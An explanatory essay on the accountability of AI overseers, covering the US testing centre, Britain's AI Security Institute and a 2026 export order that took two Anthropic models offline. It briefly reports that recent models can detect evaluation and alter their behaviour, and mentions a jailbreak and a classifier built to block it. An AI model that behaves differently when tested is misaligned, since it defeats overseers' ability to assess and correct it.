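# Whether AI regulators, auditors and international AI agencies become unaccountable powers

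## What makes an overseer's power unaccountable

A growing number of bodies outside AI companies now scrutinise frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments run institutes that test the models, and private organisations audit them. Legislators have drafted licensing schemes, and there are proposals for an international agency. An overseer here means any body that tests, audits, licenses or restrains AI developers or their models. Most debate about overseers concerns what they should make developers do. But a body strong enough to hold back a large AI company also has power over that company, the people who would have used its product and those whom a dangerous product could harm.

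The problem is older than AI. *The independence of regulatory authorities*, a survey chapter on agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and Germany's cartel office, observes that unelected institutions, outside the direct control of elected officials, shape more and more of people's lives. How much power an AI overseer holds depends on its kind:

- A testing institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026), examines a model and can publish a finding, pass it privately to ministers or keep it back.
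- A licensing regulator can stop a model's development or release by refusing permission, or simply by not answering.
- A third-party auditor, which belongs neither to the developer nor to a government, can give or withhold a clean report on a company's models or safety practices.
- A self-regulatory body, which companies in the industry set up and pay for, writes rules for its members and can discipline those who break them.
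- An international network of institutes can settle which tests count as the standard ones. An international agency, if states gave it the authority, could send inspectors across borders or forbid a model in many countries at once.

These powers overlap. An institute that can only publish may still cause a product launch to fail if a minister or a large customer acts on what it publishes.

### Answering to somebody

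In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relation between two parties. An actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a narrow definition because politicians use the word for almost any virtue in government, and he complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". The forum may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences may be a fine, a resignation, a veto on the decision or a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman with no power to give orders may report to a parliament that has it. Without the possibility of consequences, Bovens argues, the actor is only supplying information.

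This narrow definition excludes several things that officials often present as accountability. Publishing test results is transparency. It helps a forum, but an institute that publishes its results is still unaccountable if no particular forum examines them and nobody can summon its director. Consulting companies and citizens before writing a rule is participation, whereas accountability comes after the decision. A minister who gives an agency orders controls it, but does not necessarily make it explain anything.

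The word "accountability" once described subjects answering to their sovereign. In 1085 William I required the landholders of England to render a count of what they possessed, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. Bovens notes that the direction has since reversed, and authorities now answer to citizens. AI oversight needs accountability in both directions. Regulators must be able to demand records from developers, as William's agents did from landholders, and others must be able to demand records from regulators. A country can be good at one and bad at the other.

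Forums also look for different things. Ministers and parliaments ask political questions, courts ask about legality, auditors about money and procedure, professional peers about competence, and interest groups about their own concerns. An agency that answers to all of them faces conflicting standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Forums face the opposite problem, that of many hands. When a contractor designs a test, an official runs it, a committee interprets it and a minister acts on it, an outsider may struggle to establish whose decision it was.

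### Power at somebody's mercy

Bovens's definition describes a practice but doesn't explain why its absence should trouble anyone when the overseer behaves well. The philosopher Philip Pettit answers this by reviving a Roman idea of freedom as non-domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis. The common modern view requires only that nobody interferes with them.

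In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her a drink that evening, he interferes with her choice but does not dominate her, because he is acting on her terms and she can have the keys back the next day. If Bob had instead taken the keys without asking and decided each night whether she could drink, she would be at his mercy, even if he were kind and always said yes.

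Arbitrary power is the power to interfere with people who have no effective way to control or contest it. It need not be erratic or unjust, so a licensing regulator with excellent staff that had never refused a model without good cause could still hold it. Joseph Priestley made this point in 1769 about the lightly taxed American colonists, arguing that the power that could compel them to pay one penny could also compel them to pay their last.

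Discretion alone does not make power arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, whose discretion over policy does not reduce anyone's freedom so long as the bank remains answerable to a shared understanding of its goals and permitted means. Republican theorists disagree about what keeps such power from being arbitrary. Procedural accounts require effective, commonly known rules that reliably control the power, while democratic accounts require the people concerned to control it themselves, directly or indirectly. A regulator that faithfully applied a public checklist written in private by the three largest developers would do well on the procedural account but badly on the democratic one. Pettit's practical remedy is contestation, in which officials give reasons that anyone can examine, every group has an equal chance to object, and impartial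 forums hear the objections.

*Does a Mugger Dominate?* criticizes this definition, arguing that Pettit's idea of a capacity to interfere is ambiguous. On one reading it is far too broad, and on the other it amounts to the ordinary view that interference itself is the wrong. The objection is weaker when the definition is applied to an overseer rather than a mugger, because an overseer's capacity to interfere comes with a lasting institutional position.

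The theory does not favour weak government either. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism* (2003), Pettit calls the state "a two-edged sword" because people need it for protection against private power, but without constraints it may become the worse danger. A company that releases a harmful model also decides something for people who have no say. Abolishing its regulator would end the regulator's power over those people but leave the company's in place.

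Tony Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies Bovens's account of accountability and Pettit's account of non-domination to six AI governance arrangements, rating each on a scale from strong to failing. Rost rated the Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use AI strong on accountability. Manufacturers submit evidence before sale, and the agency publishes summaries of its decisions and can issue recalls. Risk scores in American criminal sentencing were rated strained on both accountability and non-domination, since defendants cannot inspect the formula that contributes to their sentence. These ratings are one analyst's judgements, and Rost offers the patterns in them as hypotheses. They also mostly assess whether the governed party's conduct is visible and open to sanction, so the high rating for medical devices largely reflects how well the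 agency can hold manufacturers to account. Congressional oversight is one of the few factors in that rating that concern who holds the agency itself to account.

### Independent and still answerable

Madalina Busuioc's *Accountability, Control and Independence* argues that an overseer can be independent and still accountable. It attributes the common assumption that more independence means less accountability to a confusion of accountability with control. Lawmakers exercise control in advance, when they fix an agency's mandate, and a ministry may exercise it while the agency works, by steering its decisions. Accountability comes afterwards, when a forum examines what the agency did. Of these, only a ministry's steering is incompatible with independence. Carrigan and Poole (2015), however, count weaker public accountability among the possible drawbacks of independence.

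An overseer can be both independent and accountable, like a central bank that sets interest rates alone and then defends them before a parliament. It can be independent but unaccountable, which is what critics of agencies usually have in mind. It can be accountable but not independent, if it files its reports and attends its hearings while a ministry dictates its decisions. Or it can be neither, if a ministry dictates its decisions and nobody outside may ask about them. Busuioc thinks gaps in accountability matter less once a ministry is in control, because an agency with little discretion has little to answer for. That seems right only if somebody can question the ministry. If the ministry steers the agency in private, outsiders may not even know whom to ask.

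Steering in private is fairly common. Busuioc interviewed directors and board members of European Union agencies, where the European Commission generally has a single vote on the board. Interviewees said the Commission got its way through warnings in preparatory meetings and through its hold on the budget. One paraphrased its attitude as "You can decide this, of course you can", followed by a question about how the board would manage without money. Busuioc used these few interviews to show that such control occurs, without claiming that it always does. They still show why an agency's formal independence, as set out in law, is a poor guide to how free it is in practice. Miroslava Scholten, in *'Independent, hence unaccountable'?* (2011), lists four things to check: whether the agency is a separate institution that lawmakers cannot easily abolish, who appoints and removes its head, who controls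 its money, and who determines what it does.

Evidence from existing regulators mostly supports Busuioc. Vincent van Langen and Martha Baxter, analysts at the OECD, reported in *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) that more independent economic regulators also use more accountability practices, such as reporting on performance and inviting comments on draft decisions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because by Bovens's standard those practices are transparency and participation, not accountability. Jan Biela's *The Accountability Regimes of Independent Agencies* (2016) addressed the question more directly by comparing who can demand information from, and sanction, four Swiss and German regulators of finance and telecommunications. It found no trade-off between independence and formal accountability, though in practice trust, the pursuit of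 reputation and international ties could transform the formal arrangement.

### Too strong, captured or too weak

People distrust AI overseers for conflicting reasons. A libertarian constitutional lawyer, or the founder of a small company waiting for a permit, is likely to fear that overseers will be too strong. *The Separation of Powers*, published by the Pacific Legal Foundation, an American legal campaign group, argues that insulating regulators in general from elected officials undermines government by consent. That view has powerful supporters. According to Feinstein (2024), the US Supreme Court has spent more than a decade upending structures that shielded agencies from the White House, and judges and scholars have justified this partly by saying that presidential control makes agencies more accountable to the people.

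One fear about strong overseers is mission creep, in which an overseer's tasks grow or drift beyond those its founders gave it. The European agencies are a precedent. Busuioc notes that few people worried about controlling the earliest ones, from the mid-1970s, because their tasks were purely informational. Agencies then multiplied, and their work came to touch on regulation and adjudication. An AI institute that starts by measuring models could follow the same path. Extra tasks are not always a mistake, since Carrigan and Poole observe that combined missions can bring synergies. But they also blur what the staff are supposed to achieve.

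Consumer advocates and the smaller rivals of large developers tend to worry about capture instead. An overseer is captured when it is steered towards the interests of those it oversees, or of the government of the day, and away from the public's. The standard work on capture by industry, Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), sets a demanding test, which claims about AI developers also have to meet. Anyone alleging capture must give a contestable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry acted on purpose and effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of the move. A rule that suits a large company is not enough by itself to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no such regulation or with an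 entirely new agency, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and they treat it as a reason to try repairing an agency before considering abolishing it.

Governments, like companies, can have a motive to capture regulators. The Regulatory Policy Institute's *Capture of independent sectoral regulators* calls political capture a key current threat, and Frank Vibert, in *Independent agencies*, describes governments re-inserting their own views into the core work of regulators. An industry can offer jobs and information that the regulator needs, while a government controls appointments and budgets. Capture by a government is also harder to identify, because elected politicians are entitled to set policy, and Doole, Stephens and Bertram (2024) warn that capture can look like the proper exercise of democratic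 power. A workable test is whether the government gives general direction openly or applies private pressure over a particular case. In van Langen and Baxter's OECD figures, 59 per cent of economic regulators can receive government guidance on long-term strategy, but only 23 per cent can receive it on individual decisions.

An AI safety researcher who has watched a model do something alarming may worry instead that overseers lack the staff, access or legal powers to matter, and that their existence falsely reassures the public. An overseer can be both weak and captured by the industry it oversees. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, because the commission satisfied popular demand for supervision that was in fact "almost entirely nominal". Scholars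 have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

Fixing one weakness in an overseer can create another. Giving a weak institute the power to license models gives companies a reason to capture it, since an established company can then use licensing to keep newcomers out. Putting an overly powerful regulator under a president's control makes it more answerable to voters but exposes it to capture by that president. Protecting its director from dismissal guards against this but makes a bad director harder to remove. Long bans on moving between regulator and industry discourage officials from doing favours for future employers, but may leave an AI overseer without people who understand the models. Doole and colleagues describe consultation as both a protection against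 capture, because it brings in diverse views, and an opening for companies to gain excessive influence.

### Four questions for any overseer

A verdict on whether some body is "accountable" tends to reflect which of these fears the speaker started with. It is more useful to ask four things that an outsider can investigate:

1. Who appoints the overseer's leaders, and who can remove them?
2. Who sees its work?
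3. Who can make it explain itself?
4. Who can reverse its decisions?

American financial regulators are one example of how overseers can be held to account. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2014), the Senate confirmed their top leaders, and a president could apparently dismiss most of them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The agencies had to send Congress periodic reports and testify on request, and Congress's audit office could investigate them. The power to reverse their decisions lay mostly with the courts. Each of these bodies has power that somebody must watch, but none could run the agency alone.

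A town's food-safety inspectorate shows, on a smaller scale, how an overseer can have wide discretion and still be accountable. An inspector who finds rats in a restaurant kitchen can close it that afternoon, which is a considerable power over the owner's livelihood. The town council appoints the head of the inspectorate and can dismiss her for misconduct but, if the rules are sound, not for closing a restaurant that a councillor likes. The owner gets a written report, and customers can read the hygiene rating on the door. A council committee can summon the head to explain a run of closures, or the absence of any after an outbreak of food poisoning. A court can lift the closure order, perhaps within days.

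Small changes would bring back the familiar worries. If the restaurant owners' association chose the head, diners would have reason to suspect capture. If the mayor could sack her at will, the mayor could press her to overlook violations at friends' restaurants. Without the court, her power to close a kitchen would be arbitrary, however fairly she used it. None of this would matter much if she could only write letters.

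In the town, outsiders can judge the evidence, since a magistrate can look at a photograph of a rat. AI overseers cannot count on this. Recent AI models, as Rost points out, can detect that someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and full access to their weights (the numbers that training produces) and training logs does not solve this problem. A court or parliament reviewing a decision to block such a model would depend on specialists, and those who know the model best are likely to work for the developer or the overseer.

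## Government testing institutes in the United States and Britain: who directs them

The United States and Britain each run an institute that can test frontier models but has no power to forbid them. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. The British institute, UK AISI, moved in July 2026 from a science ministry to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. No statute sets out what either institute must do, so the government of the day decides who directs it. During 2026, both governments brought their institute closer to the head of government.

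Who directs a testing institute matters even if the institute only measures things. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute wrote before it took its present name, describes how its staff test models. They start with automated questions and tasks, which take a few days to run. If the results worry them, they spend another week or two probing the model by hand, and in serious cases experts spend several weeks trying to get dangerous help from it. The paper says the science was too young to certify any system as safe. The staff were still working towards deciding in advance which results would count as dangerous. Until those thresholds are set, much depends on judgement, including which models and risks to test and how to interpret the results, and a minister could influence those judgements without altering any measurements.

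### The American centre loses its directors

The Biden administration set up the centre as the US AI Safety Institute. According to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), leading developers agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing. The Trump administration kept the centre and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the staff went on testing frontier models as they had under Biden. They include Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making models do what people intend.

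In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked for the AI developer Anthropic, became the centre's leader. The White House removed him four days later, which many people attributed to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The centre formally answered to NIST, and NIST to the commerce secretary, but the episode showed that the White House had the power to dismiss the centre's leader.

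Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, left in July after about three months. The Associated Press reports that he resigned. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, raised the matter in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna wrote first that Fall had resigned and later that the White House had ousted him. Resignation is the better-supported account, and it is weaker evidence of political control than Burns's dismissal. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

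Press reports then suggested that the centre was coming under more direct White House control. In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story, the three would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's dismissal. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All these sources are anonymous, and the stories differ in some details.

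A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. This reason has some merit, since a test result is of little use if it never reaches the people who decide. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press about the change thought it could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Critics feared that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, though they did not report that anyone had done so. The White House did little to allay that fear. It did not respond to the news agency's specific questions about the centre, and pointed instead to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

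An informal arrangement is also harder to question than a formal one. By the end of October, a member of Congress who wanted to know who directed the centre could have asked Lutnick, Raman, Kratsios, Cairncross or Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump had just made his AI czar. Khanna had asked Lutnick what justified the changes of leadership, the removal of documents about testing agreements with technology companies, and a halt to publishing assessments of models. He wanted answers by 1 September. According to Transformer, the removal happened in May, when a section on agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft disappeared from the Commerce Department's website without explanation. As a member of the minority party, Khanna had no power of his own to compel a reply. In Bovens's terms, he was a forum that could impose few consequences beyond bad publicity.

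### Few duties, little money

According to Transformer, the centre manages the voluntary agreements under which developers submit models for testing, evaluates foreign models and, in theory, coordinates federal agencies on AI risks. Congress has not written these duties into law, so an administration can rename the centre, give it new tasks or stop its publications without asking Congress. Developers can legally refuse to hand over a model, and officials have no legal duty to act on test results. Anyone who asked a court to order the centre to do its job would have trouble identifying a duty for the court to enforce.

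Congress controls most of the centre's small budget. The centre receives $10 million a year. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it can also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The Associated Press estimates that the annual $10 million is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer, using the larger figure, says the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

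A body like this is easier to criticise for having too little influence than for having too much power. According to Transformer, the centre played only a minor part when the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, and again when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6. The centre seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, but the results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which the president's aides, cabinet members and business allies fought out among themselves.

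Transformer's second piece of evidence comes from documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published when they released these models, which list weaknesses found by outside testers. The companies credit UK AISI with finding several and the American centre with none. The American centre may have found weaknesses and reported them privately, but now that its public reports have been halted, the public has no good way to tell.

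The centre may not stay weak. Transformer had heard that it would play a "crucial" part in voluntary standards that the White House was drawing up, and by October Reuters was reporting that it had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. If these reports are right, the centre gained some influence in the same months that it lost some independence from the White House. An overseer with no legal powers may have to give up some independence to gain influence, because its findings have only as much effect as powerful people choose to give them.

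### Britain's institute and the prime minister

UK AISI has the better reputation of the two. A minister created it in November 2023, without legislation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and with recruiting top technical people into government for less than companies pay. But the institute has no legal power to make a developer share a model, and depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

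Developers have not always shown that goodwill. In 2024 the House of Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November that developers would submit them. Rowe reported the finding in *MPs on AI*, and WiredGov carried the committee's call for the next government to name any developer that withheld its models. The demand is modest, but Rost notes that no one is obliged to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses.

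Two and a half years later, MPs were still complaining about the same weakness. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models and of any power to restrict or halt their deployment. The committee calls the institute's work invaluable but observes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when a company's view of a model's safety differs from the public assessment.

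The institute has little power over developers, but it is well connected within government. At the time of Transformer's July article, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had become interim director the previous September. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and feeds its findings into regulation. Transformer concludes that the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart, although neither has regulatory powers.

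On 22 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, reorganised Whitehall and moved the institute still closer to the centre of government. According to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, the Cabinet Office took over responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce within a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet. Speaking for the government, the Labour peer Smith said that advances on this scale need an approach that covers the whole of government and comes from its centre, Computer Weekly reported. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the wider reorganisation a mistake because it split the science ministry's work among three departments and would make coordination harder.

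Burnham and Trump made rather similar changes within a few months of each other and gave similar reasons, but Britain was much more open about directing its testing institute. Burnham's government published its change, and the minister responsible for the institute, Kanishka Narayan, answers questions in Parliament. In Washington, the public learned of the new reporting line from anonymous officials.

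Openness does not remove the conflict of interest created by the institute's new place in government. The AI Taskforce exists to drive the government's AI strategy and find opportunities for growth. In September, Jade Leung became both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced. Her double role gives the testers a voice where ministers make AI policy, but it also ties a senior figure at the institute to a body whose success ministers will probably judge by how much AI the country adopts. If a test result threatened an important product or investment, she would be the person best placed to press the concern, but she would also be among those under the most pressure to soften it.

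Parliament is the obvious check on the institute, and its experience in 2026 was mixed. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked in July for the institute to meet his members as part of their inquiry into AI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. When the institute replied, it proposed a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne wrote, and sent a copy to Narayan. The episode shows that an institute with allies in Downing Street can keep a committee waiting, though two months of silence over the summer may mean only that the office was disorganised in the middle of a departmental move.

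The move has also made it less clear which committee should oversee the institute. Byrne's committee scrutinises the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but the institute now sits in the Cabinet Office. It helps that Narayan holds a post in both departments, although the MPs who have just spent months learning about the institute do not formally scrutinise the department that runs it. In April, Rost rated the institute's accountability as adequate, citing its published evaluations, its freely available testing software and parliamentary scrutiny. That was before the reorganisation and Byrne's complaint, and the rating now looks a little generous about parliamentary scrutiny.

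The institute's leaders can reach the prime minister more directly. On 29 November de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham, and the institute published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. Publication lets MPs see what the institute tells the prime minister, but only when the institute chooses to write openly.

### From safety to security

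Both institutes have dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that a new team would study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office. Its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias or discrimination, he said, and his department was dealing with those issues elsewhere.

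Rost reads this as a loss. He counts two shifts of mandate in fifteen months and argues that the change removed civil society groups' concerns from the institute's scope, leaving the affected public with fewer ways to contest its choices. But the institute's own account of its work before the renaming supports Kyle more than one might expect. Its staff listed four priorities: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards. The list did not mention bias by name. The societal impacts team was studying whether AI could manipulate people's beliefs, and had already begun to look at criminal misuse. So Kyle was formalising a shift that was under way, and the renaming narrowed what the institute could be expected to take up more than it changed what the institute was doing. It was still a political choice, made without a vote in Parliament, and a future minister could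 reverse it just as easily.

The institute took on more functions even as its range of subjects narrowed. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release of 12 October, describes the institute working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. This goes beyond measuring models, but the mission creep is mild and sensible, since the people who test agents are likely to know how they fail. The drawback of the link to the security agencies is that work touching on intelligence or weapons is easier to keep from the public, and from most MPs, than work on bias.

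The American changes look more like redirection. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the centre to research Chinese frontier models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of their alignment with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". A government may have good reason to want these evaluations, but they test political content, which Kyle had said was not the focus of the British institute's work. An administration could one day order the centre to check American models for another party's talking points.

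What happened to that task shows how loosely the centre's remit is fixed. By August, according to press reports cited in Khanna's letter, the centre's evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on manipulated content. Khanna, an opponent of the administration, was asking it to carry out its own instruction. The centre did still examine Chinese models for other risks. In July it and UK AISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

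The second American renaming, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), came between mid-August and mid-October 2026. It seems to be mainly a change of vocabulary. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and by the end of September NIST's general page on its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), also used it. The term ordinarily means AI that far exceeds human abilities, so people who read the name that way will think the centre has a more ambitious job than it does.

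### Whether to write the institutes into law

Members of Congress have drafted two bills that would give the American centre a basis in law, according to Transformer. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in late June, would write the centre's present functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more funding, but a procedural rule prevented them from exceeding a ceiling set by the House appropriations committee. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million. It would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee the private organisations that audit models. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. In July the draft had not yet been introduced, and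 it had lost the support of most Democrats because of its treatment of state AI laws.

Some lawmakers want to move the centre out of Commerce, because a department meant to promote economic growth may not welcome bad news about a profitable industry. They have considered the departments of Energy, State and War. Each has relevant expertise, but none is disinterested. Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and War is a likely customer for the models. The smaller bill would only order a study of moving the centre.

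The British government was at one time drafting a bill on frontier AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the bill would make developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn the testing institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. That has not happened, and the institute's move into the Cabinet Office was roughly a step in the opposite direction. In April, in a written answer to an MP titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) described the institute's job as building evidence to inform government decisions, and said that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them. By October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The measures on offer then concerned cyber security and incident reporting, and in November Byrne's committee found that Britain still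 had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

There is a good case for keeping the institutes flexible. Neither UK AISI nor the American centre has a statute, yet UK AISI has several times the money and far more influence. It has had a government that wanted it to succeed. Its staff changed their priorities within a year as they learned which tests were worth running, which would have been harder if Parliament had listed the tests in an act. Developers may also be more open with a "constructive partner", as the institute's staff called it, than with an enforcer. An institute at arm's length from government might lose the access to the prime minister that gives its findings influence.

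But flexibility works only while the goodwill lasts. The American centre had much the same legal position as the British one, and within a few months it lost two directors, its public list of agreements and its freedom to publish. If Burnham's successor turned against UK AISI, no law would prevent the same from happening to it. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI whom Transformer interviewed, expects the smaller American bill to let the centre do roughly its present work slightly better. Transformer adds that legal status would help to shield the centre from political pressure and attract staff. The shield would be only partial, because a law that fixed the centre's functions would not have protected Burns unless it also specified who may dismiss the director and on what grounds.

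An act should probably set out how the institute relates to the government and the legislature, without specifying which tests it runs. It could establish the institute, protect its director from dismissal for unwelcome findings, and require the institute to give its results to a legislative committee, in confidence where necessary. A power to demand models would be a bigger step, but the British committee is right that without one, testing will continue to depend on developers' goodwill. Because this would be the first real power either institute had held over developers, the same act should let developers challenge unreasonable demands in court.

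## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The American testing centre cannot forbid a model, but its parent, the Department of Commerce, did so in June 2026 by sending a private letter under an export law to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Within hours, two of the world's most capable models were unavailable to everyone. The export law gives the people affected unusually few ways to object.

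### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

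At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It had roughly ninety minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. UK AISI, which was evaluating the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

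Lutnick wrote, without giving specifics, that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Officials told Anthropic they were worried about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly defended the order, saying that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

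Anthropic thought the jailbreak posed little danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read and repair some code, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. But it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

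Anthropic's later tests supported its case. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already signed an open letter supporting its position.

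On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also caused more refusals of harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government early access to future models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for official research. Lutnick's public explanation was that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

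Despite the settlement, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

### How the letter worked

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually does this through published rules and lists. It can act faster by informing one company, in a confidential "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without a draft rule or public comment, and a company that ignores it risks criminal and civil penalties.

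Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the bureau has fairly regularly sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment. Those letters named particular customers that might be involved in weapons programmes, and often preceded public restrictions. The government does not publish the letters because each one binds only the company that receives it. In those cases, confidentiality lets the bureau stop a shipment without alerting the buyer. It is harder to justify for a product with hundreds of millions of users, who could see that the product was gone but not why. They could not read the order until Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June.

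Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The second power was an odd basis for an order covering every foreign national, including citizens of close allies.

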